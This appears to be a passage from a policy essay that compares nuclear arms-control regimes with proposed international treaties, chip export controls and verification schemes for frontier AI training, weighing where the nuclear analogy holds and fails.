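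The MIRI agreement would be much harder to leave than the NPT, which requires three months' notice and does not make a departing state give up its nuclear plants. A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

### Published weights and non-members

The articles do not ban publishing weights. Most new models would be too small to worry the drafters, who consider it impossible to stop people using older models that anyone can already download. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them.

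The draft would limit further training of any model that predates the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, which 32 H100s could complete in 90 days. This would make it harder to turn an old model into a much more capable one, but it would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards. Reversing the biology filter in the Deep Ignorance study took less than a seven-hundredth of the compute at which monitoring would begin.

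The draft therefore depends on existing models being fairly safe, whoever uses them. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were probably not capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe, an agreement must control its use as well as its training. Open-weight models have improved since August 2025, so a treaty signed now would leave more capable models outside its control than one signed then.

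Non-members could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, but members could withdraw that access. Non-members would face the same threat of force as members. The draft compares its export rules to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and of CoCom, the Western group that restricted sales of sensitive technology to communist countries during the Cold War.

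### An agency and a chip agreement without China

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting frontier AI development continue under supervision. An International AI Agency would set standards, check compliance and help countries share in the benefits of AI, a combination taken from the IAEA's founding statute. It would grow out of the international AI summits and the government AI safety institutes that already test models. At first it would compare companies' promises with their published documents. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, and eventually inspectors might visit the largest ones to check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA adopted its model agreement for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s.

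The second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, is based on the NPT's rule for suppliers. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless the agency had found that the country met the standards. A country that failed could regain access by improving its controls. The threat of a cutoff would be effective because chips soon become outdated, so a company that cannot buy new ones falls behind.

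Few countries would need to agree at first, because the key companies in the AI chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably not include China, because of its rivalry with the United States, Chinese objections to export controls, and American fears of spying. Leaving China out would make the plan easier to start but much weaker. Chinese developers publish the leading open-weight models, and a country denied advanced chips could download these models and run them on older chips.

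Belfield also relied on assessments that relatively few chips were being smuggled. The later estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 makes that hard to accept. A registry would have to be in place before any export ban that depended on it. Belfield acknowledges that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the scheme, much as some countries resent the NPT's division between states with and without nuclear weapons.

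### The pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, first released in June 2025, describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop training above a chosen threshold. It is more a list of tools than a draft treaty. It covers chip registries, licences and limits on networking, as well as the equipment and materials for making chips, including lithography machines, specialised gases and packaging tools.

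Governments would also limit how many AI chips each manufacturer could produce. The paper bases this on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which are set according to expected legitimate demand. Chip quotas would slow the growth of computing everywhere, including in hospitals and universities, so they are a blunt way to prevent a few dangerous training runs. The MIRI draft would also allow production limits, mainly to stop a country from stockpiling chips before withdrawing from the agreement.

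The pause-button proposal does more than the other two to prevent the unapproved release of model weights. Under "model locking", chips would encrypt the weights during training. The developer could test the model, but could not publish it or move it to ordinary chips until an outside body supplied a key. The hardware might take one to five years to develop. Locking would do nothing about weights already in circulation or misuse by the developer.

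| | MIRI agreement | Belfield's two institutions | Pause button |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Training, chip clusters, chip production and research | Frontier training and exports of advanced chips | Chip production, sale and use, and release of weights |
| Who inspects | The United States and China, with a joint technical body | An International AI Agency | A new international body and national regulators |
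| What members gain | Supervised use of chips and assurance about rivals | Access to new chips and shared benefits | Licensed access to chips |
| What happens to violators | Sanctions, loss of chips and possibly attack | Loss of chip supplies | Fines, sanctions, loss of supplies or chips that stop working |
| Main nuclear model | US-Soviet data exchanges and inspections | IAEA inspections and the NPT's rule for suppliers | IAEA inspections and the Nuclear Suppliers Group |

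### What companies and governments have done

None of these regimes exists. In a letter of 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government for help with pacing frontier AI development. The letter concerned the tools that such a regime would need, but it was only a request, and employees cannot commit their companies to inspections. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo argues that such tools would let the two countries slow automated AI development without simply trusting each other.

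Of the ideas that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan discussed in November, independent evaluators inside the companies come closest to verification.

The May 2026 summit in Beijing led to official talks on AI between the United States and China. China formally announced them as an outcome of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the two governments share information about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial talks between experts. The Center for American Progress wanted the official talks to lead to a joint presidential statement, and argued that the two countries could give AI safety work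 the time it needs.

During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define "incident" and that the next exchange was due by November. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

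Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification. The announced terms do not require either country to declare its data centres, give notice of a training run or admit an inspector. The second stage of MIRI's plan for reaching its agreement includes secure communication channels, but also yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large runs, which the September deal lacks. Negotiations on limits come in the third stage.

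A communication channel can still be useful on its own. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

### The joint paper of November 2026

On 24 November, twelve researchers, including Americans and Chinese, went further than their governments with *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that the other side can check. For example, a country could replace a promise to develop AI responsibly, which is too vague to verify, with a statement that a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

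Shih and colleagues propose three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These seem to match methods that others have developed separately. Oversight seems to mean people examining records and sites, as in whole-lab inspection. Proof seems to mean technical evidence for a particular claim, such as repeating part of a training run, and infrastructure seems to mean checks built into chips, networks or data centres. Shih and colleagues say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Their paper does not commit either government to anything.

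They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools both would trust. Nuclear history suggests this matters a great deal. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls that negotiators failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection. A first AI agreement might likewise cover training at large, visible data centres and leave out research and small clusters.

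The 150-kiloton limit that followed in 1974 did not come into force until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion there. The experiment helped the two sides agree on stronger verification rules two years later. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could test the same power meter or network gateway at one data centre in each country.

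## Whether the nuclear analogy holds, premise by premise

American and Chinese engineers could find out whether a power meter works by testing it together. Nuclear-style control of AI also rests on assumptions about industry, strategy and politics that no joint experiment can settle. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. Dangerous AI requires a scarce input that governments can withhold.
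2. Inspectors can separate dangerous uses of that input from civil ones.
3. The danger begins at a definite point, which a rule can name.
4. States gain enough from an agreement to join it.
5. When inspectors detect a violation, somebody acts on it.
6. Verification can be good enough for governments to rely on.

If all six premises hold for AI, governments could control dangerous AI much as they control nuclear weapons. Several are only roughly true of nuclear weapons, so a fair test compares AI with nuclear safeguards as they work in practice.

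### A scarce input

The main critique of the comparison is *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that test. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, and the essay accepts that the supply of advanced chips is highly concentrated. Nvidia dominates their design, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture. TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. But the essay expects Chinese companies to learn to do this work themselves, since they have a strong economic reason to try. It adds that export controls have not stopped smuggling, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

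Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but there are nine nuclear powers, perhaps soon ten. The comparison is odd, because TSMC and ASML are companies that supply a technology, while the nuclear powers are states that have acquired a weapon. Comparing suppliers with suppliers still supports his conclusion, since by Belfield's count each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

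Uranium is also less scarce than the critique implies. It is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and more than a dozen countries have mined it. But most countries lack the equipment to enrich it. Governments therefore withhold enriched uranium, which is a manufactured product, and the machines that make it, much as they do with AI chips.

It is harder to say whether China can already make enough chips for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output would equal the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

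The main bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result, about 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even assuming Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Export controls also keep the best lithography machines out of China, which probably cannot replace them before 2030.

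Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July, and *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) reports the shares of the two largest suppliers in the first half of the year. But Washington had restricted Nvidia's sales and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, so these shares show who sells in China rather than how much computing power China has.

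But a small share of a very large total is still a lot of computing. A tenth of Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 88,000 H100s, which on paper could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 33 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. Export controls can therefore keep China well behind the United States for the rest of the decade, but they cannot keep it below any compute threshold now in law. Similarly, a country with 4 per cent of the world's plutonium would be far behind the leaders but could still build many bombs.

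Nobody can withhold chips from the United States. In a treaty that binds both countries, the concentration of the chip industry would help mainly because inspectors would have few factories to watch. So Brundage is more convincing about monitoring, and AI Frontiers is more convincing about withholding chips.

### Separating dangerous from civil uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and many countries do without it. An AI Frontiers essay contrasts this with AI, which has uses in nearly every industry. Even armed forces will probably use AI more for tasks like planning and maintenance than in weapons. The essay concedes that a model might help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might having more physicists, and no government regulates physics degrees the way it regulates weapons.

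Nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for reactors or for bombs. No similar test exists for an AI model's weights, because the same file can help both a doctor with a question about a virus and someone who wants to spread it.

Biological weapons may be a closer parallel than nuclear weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look unlike anything in civilian industry, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and it usually stands in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. The United States and Russia limited their missiles by treaty for decades, while the Biological Weapons Convention still has no international inspectorate, though disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed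 to that. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, because they are nearly as conspicuous as silos but one cluster may do commercial, scientific and military work in the same week.

A treaty could cover only very large training runs, without trying to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. It would affect few organisations, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A hospital using a finished model would not face inspections. The treaty would not address dangers that come from how people use a model, or from a small amount of further training.

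AI Frontiers would rather govern AI through bodies that already set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such standards can be strictly enforced. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. If American officials find that a country's aviation oversight falls short of the international standards, its airlines cannot open new routes to the United States.

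Rules of this kind suit an AI system that reads X-rays or helps to fly a plane, because a known company is selling a product and wants permission. They do much less about a secret training run, or about an anonymous user who has removed a model's safeguards and has no licence that could be revoked. AI Frontiers raises the concern that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy from these more practical measures. That may be true for a small foreign ministry, but sector rules would still leave these two problems, which nuclear-style controls are meant to address.

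### Where danger begins

A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and having even an old, crude one changes how every other state treats it. AI Frontiers instead groups AI with aircraft carriers, engines and electricity, whose value to a country depends on their quantity and quality. On that view, a model just above a legal threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, so any threshold is arbitrary.

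But nuclear safeguards mostly operate before a state has a bomb, and the danger before that point also grows by degrees. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had no bomb, but it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's 20 per cent threshold for highly enriched uranium is also a convention. Governments manage the growing danger by considering breakout time, the time a state would need to build a weapon once it decided to. Brundage describes the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement as an attempt to keep breakout time at about a year so that diplomats could respond.

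An arbitrary limit can therefore work if it leaves enough time to react, but with AI there may not be enough time. Brundage thinks the most dangerous activities might take months, but that some important changes could take hours, minutes or even seconds. For example, a company might switch off a safety feature because it was slowing down an automated research project. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. In Iran, inspectors could follow large-scale enrichment fairly well, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon.

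AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might bring back a sharp threshold by giving the first country to build it a lasting advantage, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. If such an advantage is possible, governments have a strong reason to set a limit, but they still would not know where to set it. When the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, people saw the flash more than 100 miles away, whereas an AI developer might pass the decisive point through a series of ordinary improvements and recognise it only afterwards. A treaty would therefore have to set its limit well below the point of danger, as the MIRI draft does, even though this would forbid many harmless models.

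Thresholds for particular abilities, such as OpenAI's "High" level in biology, are easier to defend. The ability grows gradually, but a government can decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much and test for it. These thresholds apply to finished models, so inspectors cannot use them to decide in advance which training runs to stop.

### What states gain by joining

A state has a reason to join an agreement when:

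rivals' restraint + technology received > freedom given up + secrets exposed

None of these has a natural unit, but the comparison shows why the NPT attracted so many members. A country with no weapons programme gave up an option it might never have used. In return it gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build nuclear weapons, and a claim to reactors, fuel and medical isotopes. American allies could also rely on American nuclear weapons for protection.

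For many countries, an offer of AI chips or access to the best models would be similarly attractive. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure, data and computing power than about writing their own rules. Middle powers are becoming less interested in strict governance because they fear being left without the technology. A supplier could therefore ask for a lot in return, including inspections.

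The weak point in offering countries AI access in return for commitments is reliability. The NPT recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable in June 2026 because of one American order. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states whose normal supplies fail, and an AI agency could similarly reserve computing time in several countries. Open-weight models also make the offer less valuable, since a country can have a model about three months behind the best without making any commitments.

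China is the hardest country to persuade this way. Export controls had stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 there, and by the time President Trump agreed to allow the sales, Beijing had switched to promoting Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Jensen Huang says Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market. China has been cut off once and will not value a promise of chips very highly, and the United States does not need the offer. The main benefit an agreement could give each country is the other's restraint.

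Neither the United States nor China seems ready to accept a treaty with outside verification. Chatham House judges that the United States has no incentive to bind its own companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training methods. Daley argues that the choice depends on how each side sees the race. If a small lead is unlikely to last, both gain from advance warning of the other's largest training runs. If a lead could become permanent, the country behind would welcome such warning, but the leader would do better to stay out of an agreement. Many Cold War treaties rested on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, but a country that expected to win the AI race outright would not accept this.

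Brundage is more hopeful about narrower aims, because hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easier to build. Minimum safety and security standards, checked everywhere that has a lot of computing power, would assure each country that the others were meeting them.

The nuclear powers also began without restraint. In Baker's account, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 convinced leaders that they had to do more, and the NPT opened for signature six years later. Chatham House says durable AI governance may likewise come only after a crisis. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger of atomic weapons plain to everyone, while experts still disagree about whether and when AI will threaten global security.

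Some proposals avoid the need for inspections by aiming for less. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* keeps the nuclear practices of declaring limits and maintaining crisis channels, but gives up on halting AI development. It favours rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a person to authorise any use of lethal force. A country can adopt such a rule without inspecting anyone, but the rule would not stop a dangerous training run.

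### From detection to action

The IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish. As Wasil explains, it refers violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response, and enforcement depends largely on the great powers. Enforcement has turned out very differently in three nuclear cases.

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council the next month, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the first North Korean nuclear test. Inspectors later returned for a time, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced that the country had built an extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon*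 (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the agency followed the work through satellite pictures and public sources. The agency can monitor the programme's growth this way but cannot stop it.

Syria secretly built a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, but Israel stopped the project by bombing it in September 2007. The IAEA's board referred Syria to the Security Council in 2011, which took no action. Inspectors could settle the matter only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. In August 2026, 19 years after the bombing, they visited the site and a second location, where they found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi confirmed that the reactor had been nearly complete and could have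 produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026)). The board then voted to close the case (Al-Monitor's *UN watchdog formally ends probe into Assad-era nuclear sites* (2026)).

Iran has faced nearly every kind of response. After whistleblowers exposed its secret programme, the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions led to the 2015 agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018 and the agreement weakened. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026.

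The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less. The IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium since the bombing, and it does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran had declared the plant shortly before the war, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. Iran now refuses to discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack (Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Brundage observed during the bombing that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about Iran, and that this did not prevent a war.

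Force therefore worked in Syria and did serious damage in Iran, but it did not follow from a decision by the inspectors or the Security Council in either case. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose making such action the basis of AI deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected to be sabotaged. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

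The idea's one real advantage is that it needs no treaty or Security Council vote. But the attacker has to act in time. Bombing a data centre after a training run achieves little if the owner has copied the weights elsewhere, and Colossus 2 could in principle finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about two days. Rivals might have longer to stop a project to build superintelligence, which would presumably involve months or years of research, provided they recognised what they were seeing.

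Deterrence also requires the other side to know about the threat, while a cyberattack usually depends on secrecy. A state that revealed how it could disrupt a rival's data centre would give the rival a chance to fix the weakness. An air strike is easier to threaten openly, but China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran when they were struck in 1981, 2007 and 2025.

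A milder response is for the other side to stop complying too. After the United States concluded that Russia had built a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it spent several years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, then left the treaty in 2019. Detecting the violation kept the United States from being the only side still bound by the treaty, but it didn't save the treaty. Two countries that limited AI training could rely on the same response, as long as the one that had complied could catch up quickly.

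### How much verification is enough

When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of unexplained tremors, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical calculation.

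Suppose, as a made-up example, that instruments left 100 tremors unexplained each year, that five of them were secret nuclear tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 14 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, and a 31 per cent chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no number between three and seven would suddenly make a ban verifiable. Each government was deciding how much risk and how many foreign inspectors it would accept.

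According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, because a higher figure would require many more measurements. An AI treaty would likewise need to specify the smallest undeclared training run that inspectors must detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how soon.

Opponents of a treaty can always ask for better figures. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by detonating it in a very large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody could be sure how practical it was, because that depended on the rock, the digging and the other evidence the work would leave. Opponents assumed that cheating would be easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be and what would happen to a state caught doing it. Distributed training could cause the same dispute in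 a debate over AI.

Daley also argues that better instruments can make agreement harder. Records that prove a training run stayed below a limit may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how many of its chips fail. As AI gets better at inferring such details, the inspected country has more reason to restrict the records. Its rival then becomes less certain about compliance and demands more access. To slow this cycle, Daley suggests that the two sides measure in advance how much each instrument reveals, and let the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept. Seismologists from many countries spent two decades on joint tests that later shaped the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty, but AI negotiators would have to work much faster.

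Baker's review of nuclear verification gives more reason for optimism. The Additional Protocol and the strongest systems for checking American-Russian arms limits and test bans have had no known major failure. Seven states have pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the NPT (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia), but none acquired one while still a member. Baker also knew of no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. This suggests that the checks deter cheating at declared sites, though they may also encourage cheats to build elsewhere.

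Baker concludes that verifying limits on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. Engineers would first need to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start a limited inspection system that they could quickly expand. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before moving on to long-range ones.

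This is good advice, but the history behind it is less comforting. The IAEA had inspected under comprehensive agreements for about two decades before it learned from Iraq how much its inspections missed. There was still time to correct that mistake because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. With AI, the first serious failure might come sooner after inspections begin and do more harm.

### Two test cases

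Suppose a government trains a model with 10^27 FLOP at a single site. To finish in 90 days, it would need about 320,000 H100s drawing 320 megawatts. Now suppose six people download an open-weight model with a trillion weights, remove its safeguards and ask it to help them make a dangerous virus. They would need to rent 16 H100s, for about $1,500 a day in total.

| Premise | A state training at one large site | A group using a downloaded model |
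|---|---|---|
| 1. Scarce input | Needed, and holds for monitoring | Fails, because a few rented chips are enough |
| 2. Separable uses | Needed only to distinguish large training runs from other work | Fails, because the same weights serve every use |
| 3. Definite point | An agreed compute threshold is enough | Needed before release, as a test of what the model can do |
| 4. Reasons to join | Needed from that state and its main rivals | Needed from every country whose developers might publish such a model |
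| 5. Action after detection | Needed, and uncertain | Needed against the developer before release, and left to the police afterwards |
| 6. Good enough verification | Needed, and within reach for a site this large | Possible for releases, but not for private use |

The large site is close to the nuclear case. Satellites could find it, its owner would have to get the chips from one of a few manufacturers, and inspectors would have several ways of recognising a training run if the government let them in. If the government refused, rivals would still know roughly what they were facing, as they do with North Korea. The weak premises are the two political ones, that the state would join an agreement and that anybody would act. Better instruments could make the state more likely to join by making the agreement less intrusive, but they would do little to make anybody act.

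If the same government spread the run over dozens of smaller sites, the first and last premises would also weaken, and inspectors would depend more on chip records than on satellites.

The six people have made no promises, and their chip use looks like that of thousands of ordinary businesses, so no inspector has a reason to visit them. Controls modelled on nuclear safeguards could have helped only before the developer published the weights. Success at that stage depends on the third and fourth premises. Somebody has to test the model properly, and every country with a leading developer has to be willing to hold back a model that fails. One country acting alone might gain only a few months.

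The group still needs more than a model. The physical ingredients of a virus are much easier to get than plutonium, but the group may well have to order DNA from a company that makes it. Governments could require these companies to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used.
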